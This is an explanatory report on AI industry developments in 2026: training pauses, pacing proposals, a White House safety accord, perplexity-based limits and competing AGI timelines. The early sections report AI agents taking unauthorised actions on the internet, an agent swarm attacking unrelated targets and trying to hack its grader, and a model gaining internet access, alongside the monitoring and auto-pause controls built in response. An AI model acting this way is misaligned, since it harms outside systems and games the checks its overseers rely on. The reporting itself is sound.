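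The summer's accidents led both companies to act without waiting for the others. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). It also added monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

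Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 1 September. Its models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during hacking tests, in one case because an outside contractor had set up the test environment wrongly. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the training had restarted by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause. Some product teams also stopped developing new features, and reassigned staff had to meet set security goals before returning to their old jobs.

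These pauses were narrow, and both followed failures. They show that the companies will give up some speed after an accident, but are little evidence of whether they would do so to prevent one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted predictable, industry-wide slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

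### Amodei's essay and OpenAI's second pause

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. He worried about recursive self-improvement and about the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

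His plan had three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way.
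- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He believes that spending even one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

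Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, and AI shares fell sharply. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS, the company explained that it had called for a slower pace largely because it expected developers could soon train models able to automate AI research completely, which today's models could not do. This is narrower than Amodei's essay, which had discussed slowing improvements to "the capabilities of AI models" in general. The prospectus goes further: the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Investors therefore could not assume that Anthropic would slow down just because its chief executive had said the industry must.

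OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI explained that it did so after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This pause was shorter than the one in August but covered much more. OpenAI later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Around the same time it called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons.

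OpenAI carried on with the rest of its business during the pause. On 29 September it presented a range of new products, including a personal assistant, at its developer conference. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported during Altman's speech that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI had earlier been moving faster than some of its own safety staff thought wise. Altman also postponed OpenAI's public share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

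### The White House accord

On the same day, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems.
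- An internal team will check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the whole arrangement.

None of this limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon, two of the four largest owners of AI compute, are outside the agreement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

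The accord may still affect the pace of development later, because nobody can enforce a limit on companies without knowing what they are doing internally. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the controls into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as an achievement in itself, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

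### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specified milestone. The limits would depend partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next *token*, or fragment of text.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log *p* over text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of *e*^(−0.99), or 37%.

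| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 holds a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 reasons usefully in steps |
| Below 0.80 | 45% or more | Large advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Models answer long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | More such advances, of unknown kinds |

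Small improvements in the score have thus come with large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. That is a good reason to stop and check at agreed points, but the proposal is too incomplete to have slowed anyone yet. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Reuters found that the proposal also left open what the safety milestone was, how to measure it and who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

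Perplexity also misses a lot of progress. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from the later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

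Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable score, 0.819, only because its model uses OpenAI's token system and OpenAI let it use the same test. The test consists of OpenAI's internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so most outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

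OpenAI still gave something up by publishing the scores, since they show competitors how far it has got. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, called perplexity "a natural metric to track" and urged other companies to publish theirs.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies must slow down enough to develop it safely. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted better alignment and protection against theft before it began, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay.

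Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also put sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that these projects would make up for part of the delay.

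Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research intended to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

At today's pace, the 14-day wait would have little effect. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 153 days apart. If each generation took that long and the wait delayed the next one by the full 14 days, the interval would grow to 167 days, about 9% longer. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model. A 60-day wait could lengthen the interval by as much as 39%, and a 90-day wait by as much as 59%.

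A fixed waiting period does little to slow development now. It would have a much larger effect if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the situation that worries Amodei most, provided that the company kept to the rule. Even an AI that could design and train its successor instantly could complete only about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, and only four to six with a 60- to 90-day wait.

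A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's response. They proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people superintelligence may become, and said these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They also wanted companies to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new threshold, starting with people's ability to monitor the models. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

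OpenAI's plan depends on agreement among the companies, whereas Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to have the power to block training or release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They said they want a common standard because OpenAI had paused in September without knowing whether its competitors were being equally careful.

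### Whether the delay is real, and what it costs

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay had happened. Only the company knew the original date and will see training begin, and it alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The waiting period would be hard for outsiders to verify too, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

The outside evaluators could answer part of this objection. Anthropic has begun working with them, and under Amodei's September plan they would verify that a company keeps its commitments. People with an employee's access should be able to tell whether a large pretraining run has started. But until the evaluators publish what they have seen, the public has to rely on Anthropic for the dates.

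The blog's second complaint is that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, the company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft, and listed this among the risks to the business. Five weeks later, after its shares had begun trading, it presented the delay as leadership on safety.

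The earlier disclosure makes the November announcement less impressive but the delay more believable. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The disclosure also means that Anthropic had already decided to wait when OpenAI published its proposals in November, so the delay was not a response to them.

Tech Trenches also objects that the products customers pay for arrived on schedule. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the shares began trading. But a delay to a pretraining run should not affect models that Anthropic has already trained. It would affect sales in 2027, when the company would otherwise have had a new model to release. Anthropic is also holding back some newer models from general release until it can detect misuse better.

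A six-week delay could put a company at a considerable disadvantage because the leading companies are so close. If the compute used in the largest training runs continues to grow fivefold a year, it will grow by about 20% in six weeks. Customers also switch quickly. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, users of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, spent more in a week on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years, according to The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*.

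Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Investors may have thought six weeks was too short to matter, or expected a reputation for safety to attract customers.

Amodei relies on that second possibility. He argues that responsible companies attract better staff and customers, so others copy them in a "race to the top", but admits that a company that leads in order to set an example also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers far from adequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

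If the dates are accurate, Anthropic's delay means it isn't carrying out its largest training run as fast as possible, at least until January. Anthropic raised its safety requirements and then waited to meet them, so the delay doesn't show that it is going more slowly than its own rules allow. The delay also doesn't show that rivals have stopped affecting its speed, because six weeks may be the longest the company thinks it can wait.

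### What the governments object to

The Trump administration does not want to limit the speed of development. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Bessent objected that China would not pause if America did.

In early June, Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government confidential access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Such a review could delay a release, but the company could still use the model in its own research.

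China's government has objected to American controls on chip exports since the United States introduced them in 2022. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, which is to keep those controls while holding talks with Beijing on AI safety. China would have to accept limits on its AI from a country that was also trying to hold it back. The White House has nevertheless begun some cooperation with China by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

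Amodei replies to Bessent that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The best Chinese open-weight models were six or seven months behind in October, at least in hacking, so a six-week delay would use up about a fifth of that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Waiting 60 to 90 days before every new generation of models could use up the whole lead within two to four generations. That is the worst case, because Chinese companies learn from the American leaders' work and would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed down.

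## When the companies say AGI will arrive

A six-week delay matters much more if AGI is a year away than if it is twenty years away. Most company leaders who give a date expect AGI by about 2030, and a few people in the industry say it has already arrived.

### The leaders' dates

Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders in August 2026 for TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, Altman said he expected the company to have by the end of the year an internal system that it would call AGI. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from around June, uses his own term, "powerful AI". Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) discusses recursive self-improvement but gives no date for AGI. Hassabis and Musk spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Zuckerberg's statement comes from his 2025 letter on personal superintelligence, and DeepSeek founder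 Liang Wenfeng's comes from a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr.

| Speaker | What they expect | When | Stated confidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, August 2026 | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | By the end of 2026 | Expects it | Forecast |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI, September 2026 | Progress at its present speed, continuing into recursive self-improvement | The next few years | "Strong expectation" that it could happen | Forecast |
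| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | "Strong progress" | Target |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, mid-2026 | Powerful AI | In a year or two | Likely, if scaling laws hold | Forecast |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, January 2026 | A system with all human cognitive abilities | By the end of the decade | 50% | Forecast |
| Elon Musk, xAI, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | "Might" for 2026, firmer for 2027 | Forecast |
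| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, July 2025 | Superintelligence | "In sight" | None | Forecast without a date |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek, July 2024 | AGI | In two, five or ten years | Sure only that it will come in our lifetime | Forecast |

None of these is a schedule. Anthropic does plan to start pretraining its next model in January 2027, but that is not a date for AGI.

Altman and Musk give the earliest dates, but Altman's forecast is much easier to fulfil because OpenAI decides what it calls AGI and could count an internal system it never releases. Hassabis sets a far higher standard, under which a system missing even one human ability wouldn't qualify. Some of the gap between 2026 and 2030 therefore comes from different definitions, and Altman and Hassabis may disagree less about the technology than their dates suggest.

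Amodei thinks powerful AI is likely if *scaling laws* hold for another year or two. These laws describe the regular relationship between the compute that goes into a model and how capable it becomes, and he says more than a decade of evidence supports them. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down. If it does, powerful AI could come later than he forecast without the forecast having been wrong.

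Mark Chen, who runs research at OpenAI, told TIME that the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out that there is no scale for measuring this. Even if there were, the last 20% could take longer than the first 80%.

Altman was vaguer at an Amazon conference on 1 December. He predicted that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). That prediction would be hard to disprove. He also called OpenAI's next class of models the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

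### OpenAI's targets for 2026 and 2028

OpenAI's two research targets are more specific. Altman announced them on a livestream in October 2025, calling them the core thrust of the company's research and saying it was "plausible" that OpenAI would meet them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On the same livestream, Pachocki described the automated researcher as a system that could deliver larger research projects on its own. Fortune (2026) says the system would also set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

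| | Research intern | Automated AI researcher | AGI, in OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days | Larger research projects | Most economically valuable work |
| Human role | People direct it | People supervise it | "Highly autonomous" |
| Date | September 2026 | March 2028 | None |

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target. Later that month, Altman told developers, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026). The evidence is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how its researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

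OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, so this is about 25 agent hours per researcher workday. Until June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. The ratio counts an agent's hours equally whether it finds a bug or reaches a dead end. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

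The success rates, which are more relevant to the target, generally rose between January and July for both easy and hard tasks. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the target includes tasks that take days. OpenAI also used another AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an unclear outcome.

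Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. This complaint about the procedure is fair, and it will apply again in March 2028, because OpenAI hasn't said how large a project the automated researcher must handle or how little help it may have. But some of OpenAI's evidence would be hard to produce by choosing a convenient definition. Its researchers now post fewer requests for technical help on an internal channel. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team has ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had already told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, over a human intern for most tasks.

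OpenAI met its first target, which was modest. The system still counts as an intern despite the interventions, because human interns also need direction and occasional help. But the interventions show how much remains to be done by 2028. High-level planning makes up only a minimal share of what the agents write, and people still choose the research priorities and judge the results. An automated researcher would have to do much more of this work itself.

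Even then it would not be AGI under the charter, because AI research is only one occupation. A system that was excellent at designing training runs but poor at managing a building site might still matter more than one that was mediocre at everything, since it could speed up the development of all later AI. Pachocki writes that AI only has to surpass enough human abilities, not match all of them, to be very useful or very dangerous. On the day OpenAI published Pachocki's essay, Willison (2026) remarked that recursive self-improvement seemed to be the company's "new AGI".

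### What Anthropic expects of self-improving AI

Anthropic's published expectations are less exact. In September Amodei attributed that year's acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors, and Anthropic said it expected developers to be able to train models soon that could fully automate AI research. "Soon" is too vague to check as a forecast. The company's prospectus comes closer to setting a target, since it treats having AI develop its successors as central to the business, but it doesn't give a date either.

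Anthropic is acting as though AGI is near. In his June essay, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive faster. A government could then block a model that failed. He later proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, which would make little sense if he thought such models were decades away.

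Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark goes further, writing in his newsletter that he believes we are in the early stages of the *singularity*, which he defines as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. His example is an automated system that found a complete proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of its run. A computer program then checked every step. People usually use the word for something more drastic, a runaway growth in machine intelligence. Under Clark's definition, a specialist field could enter the singularity while the rest of the economy carried on as before.

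The idea of a runaway loop is old. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The report finds that observers disagree about whether this loop has begun. Some see its early stages, while others see researchers using a more ordinary tool in work that people still run.

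OpenAI's figures provide some support for both sides. The agents' hours overtook the researchers' within a few months, as might happen at the start of a loop. But people still do nearly all the planning, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than its measures of agent use, in line with Amdahl's law.

### Predictions that have come due

A fair rule is to count a prediction as correct if the event, as an ordinary listener would have understood it at the time, happened by the last date given. If that date hasn't passed, the prediction is pending. A wrong prediction counts less against a speaker who said "may" than against one who said "will", and a speaker who said only "could" has predicted very little.

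| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020: AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | July 2025 | Miss |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | April 2026 | Miss |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Miss for software in general, roughly a hit inside Anthropic |
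| Amodei, March 2025: AI may be writing essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Miss |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | Hit, on OpenAI's definition |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Pending |
| Altman, August 2026: an internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | End of 2026 | Pending |

Amodei made his predictions about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He spoke of "the code" without saying whose, and most listeners would have taken him to mean software in general. That October he said the 90% figure had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. In his June 2026 essay he wrote that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Although he made this claim fifteen months after the original, it is weaker, because "most"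 can mean much less than 90% and the companies that build the models are likely to be their heaviest users. His original prediction was right about the direction of change but much too early for software written outside these companies.

Amodei's forecast for powerful AI has been moving later. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so almost no outcome could prove him wrong. Anthropic was firmer in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a little under two years away. In Amodei's essay fifteen months later, it was still one to two years away, or roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028.

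Parts of his description have come true. He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and in September an unreleased OpenAI model proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios reported. But mathematics is only one field, and it is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check the answers. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure.

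Musk has the worst record of the three because he has repeatedly moved the date. In 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people by 2025, in 2024 he expected it to pass the smartest human by 2026, and in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2027. When the second deadline passed, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6 Astra, which even in September scored below half on automating office workflows. Musk didn't limit his prediction to mathematics or programming, where it could be defended.

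All the missed predictions were too early, as one would expect if the companies' forecasts were biased toward early dates. But there are only a handful of predictions, and people tend to remember the boldest ones. The one prediction that clearly came true was a company's own target, and a company has more control over meeting its own target than over when the field reaches AGI.

### Saying that AGI has arrived

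OpenAI could fulfil Altman's end-of-year forecast at any time, because the forecast depends on what the company says. Eight days after TIME published his interview, OpenAI released Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Business Standard noted that OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, Altman had said that AGI was at best "an irrelevant marketing term", Hindustan Times reported.

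Brockman did not use one fixed definition of AGI. In remarks that Siegler quotes, he called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought that in a couple of years people might date its creation to about the time he spoke. Fortune (2026) reports that he linked the start of the AGI era to AI that can operate a computer as a person does, an idea he has had since he started at OpenAI in 2015. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, cites another of the company's definitions, systems "generally smarter than humans". Operating a computer well is a sensible thing to look for because most office jobs involve it, but it is a much lower standard than the charter's, which requires outperforming people at most valuable work.

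Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was more definite, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulating OpenAI. ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) quotes the post. Huang didn't define AGI in it, but he said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were coming. Brockman replied that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it from this model, the last one or the next one. Several people objected on X that Astra didn't match human thinking under all conditions.

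It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, which points to his interest as a seller of chips. He had also come close to one on an earnings call in late August, when he said Nvidia could claim to have already achieved AGI for many tasks, according to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. This is a weak claim, because ordinary software has outdone people at many tasks for decades. Huang also said the industry had no agreed definition of intelligence, let alone a way to measure AGI.

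On the call, he cited as evidence a perfect score by Nvidia's AVO system on ARC-AGI-3, the test that puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions. AVO ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose weights Nvidia had not changed. The model scored 30.16% by itself. It reached 100% after Nvidia added a memory that persisted when the model ran out of room for text, and a supervisor program that detected repeated failures and prompted the model to try something else. About three hours after the announcement, François Chollet, who created the test, pointed out that AVO had played only the public demonstration games, so its result did not amount to a perfect score on the benchmark.

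Nvidia's result shows how much a model's surroundings can add to its abilities, which makes it harder to say when a model became AGI. The result doesn't support a claim about most human work. Nobody in these exchanges showed that a system had met the charter's definition, and the people who announced AGI relied on looser ones.

### Why the dates might run early

Money is the most obvious reason for executives to say AGI is near. 新智元's article argues that Altman has to produce AGI before OpenAI goes public, because by then Anthropic would be listed, profitable and worth twice as much as OpenAI. OpenAI spends about twice what it earns, so it needs investors whether or not it lists soon. In late September, Altman told CNBC that he had no timeline for a public offering. An investor who expects AGI this year will put up with losses that would look reckless if AGI were fifteen years off. Huang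 benefits too, because companies that expect AGI soon buy more of Nvidia's chips.

Early dates also help with recruitment. A young researcher who believes one company is about to build AGI has a strong reason to join it, and perhaps to accept its working hours. The Information described a constant line of AI PhDs around OpenAI's booth at a conference, though pay and reputation could explain that equally well. People who think AGI is near are also more likely to found an AI company or stay at one, so the staff can be sincere and still lean towards early dates.

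Lobbying is a third motive, and it isn't always a cynical one. Legislators have less reason to hurry if AGI is due in 2040. Amodei's June essay urges a slow-moving Congress to act at once, and its argument depends on powerful AI being a year or two away. Anthropic published the essay with a legislative proposal and a policy on job losses, and plans to put substantial money behind them.

But early dates can also work against a company's interests. Amodei used his to ask for rules that would let a government block Anthropic's own models, and Pachocki used his expectation of rapid progress to argue that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A company that wanted only sales and light regulation would do better to call AI a helpful tool. Motives like these are a reason to discount the dates somewhat, but they aren't evidence of what the right date is.

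### What insiders can see

The companies know some things that others don't. Pachocki recalls that in mid-2023 an OpenAI research project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him the company could scale up the training of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released its first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. For more than a year, a few people at OpenAI had good evidence of this change, while outside forecasters could only guess at it.

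The gap between released and unreleased models can be large even when a company has just launched its best product. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and disclosed five days later that a stronger, unreleased model had solved the Millennium Prize problem. Anyone judging the state of AI by the products on sale that week was out of date, as they had been in the spring, when Anthropic was holding back Mythos.

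This kind of knowledge is most useful for short-term predictions. Someone who has tested the next model can say a lot about what customers will have in six months but much less about 2030, because by then researchers will have trained several generations of models that nobody has designed yet. It also covers what AI can do but not how quickly people will use it. That may explain why OpenAI met an eleven-month target for its own research while Amodei's six-month prediction about code did not come true. His prediction depended on thousands of other companies changing how they worked, and he had no inside knowledge of them.

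Outsiders can check very little of this. Pachocki bases his strong expectation of continued progress on "internal results" that his essay doesn't give. OpenAI's report on research acceleration is more open, and the company wants a law requiring developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It has also promised to keep publishing voluntarily, within limits that protect security and trade secrets. For now, the companies choose which measurements to release and when. Altman's forecast is especially hard to check because the event he predicts would take place inside OpenAI, which would also decide whether it had happened.

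### The promise to help a rival

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful, "value-aligned" rival that is close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This promise depends on a forecast, because the typical trigger is that the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The details would be worked out in case-by-case agreements.

The promise to help the leader is meant to prevent a dangerous sprint at the end. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a follower cuts its precautions because it minds losing. A follower that would gladly help the leader has no reason to cut them, so the leader can be more careful too. The promise works only if the leader believes it, which is difficult when the company that made it also decides whether its conditions have been met.

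Amodei thinks powerful AI is likely within a year or two, and his definition of it is at least as demanding as the charter's definition of AGI. If OpenAI agreed with his forecast and expected Anthropic to build it, the two-year condition would be met. For the trigger to apply, OpenAI would also have to accept that Anthropic was ahead, value-aligned and careful enough.

That last condition is hard to apply when the leaders are so close together. Suppose OpenAI sees an 80% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and gives itself and Anthropic a 40% chance each of being first. If "success" means getting there first, Anthropic's chance is below 50% and OpenAI can keep competing. If it means building AGI at all, Anthropic's chance could easily exceed 50%, since the second company might be only weeks behind. The charter doesn't specify which meaning applies. Under the stricter reading,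 the promise is least likely to apply when the race is closest, which is also when the danger is greatest in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

OpenAI also has an interest in how it answers these questions. It can avoid having to help a rival by judging it careless or further from AGI than it says. Altman left the promise to help out of the principles he published in April 2026. If Brockman's view of Astra is right and OpenAI has already built AGI, no rival can get there first, and the promise would no longer apply.

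## When researchers and forecasters expect AGI

Most researchers and forecasters outside the companies expect human-level AI later than the companies' leaders do, typically in the 2040s or 2050s. But the large surveys behind those dates came before the advances of summer and autumn 2026. In November, a few specialist forecasters who had long expected AGI sooner than most people brought their dates forward to 2027.

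### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it listed everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI research venues and found email addresses for 92% of them. About 18,500 of the addresses worked. In October 2023, 2,778 people (a 15% response rate) answered at least one question and received $50 each.

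A low response rate matters most if people with unusual views are more likely to reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that most groups replied at similar rates, but researchers with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the average rate.

The survey's main question was when HLMI, the threshold based on tasks, would exist. Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Half gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

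AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the 1,714 curves. The average curve reached a 10% chance in 2027 and a 50% chance in 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

The average curve does not show what a typical researcher expects. If half the respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90% and the other half put it at 10%, the average would be 50%, even though nobody gave that answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, pointed out in a summary for AI Impacts that individual answers did vary widely.

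### Why two similar questions gave such different dates

AI Impacts asked other respondents about FAOL, the threshold based on occupations. Their 774 answers gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for HLMI, even though both definitions concern what is feasible and occupations consist of tasks.

Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether researchers expected to have AI that did everything better than people and then leave it unused for generations. The results don't imply that any researcher believed this, because each person answered only one of the two questions. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI, and the difference in their answers must come largely from the wording.

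Grace and her colleagues have no firm explanation. One possibility is that "every task" is abstract, while "all occupations" makes people think of particular jobs, such as surgeon or judge, and give a date for the hardest one to automate. Another is that "automation" makes people think of employers replacing their staff, regardless of the definition.

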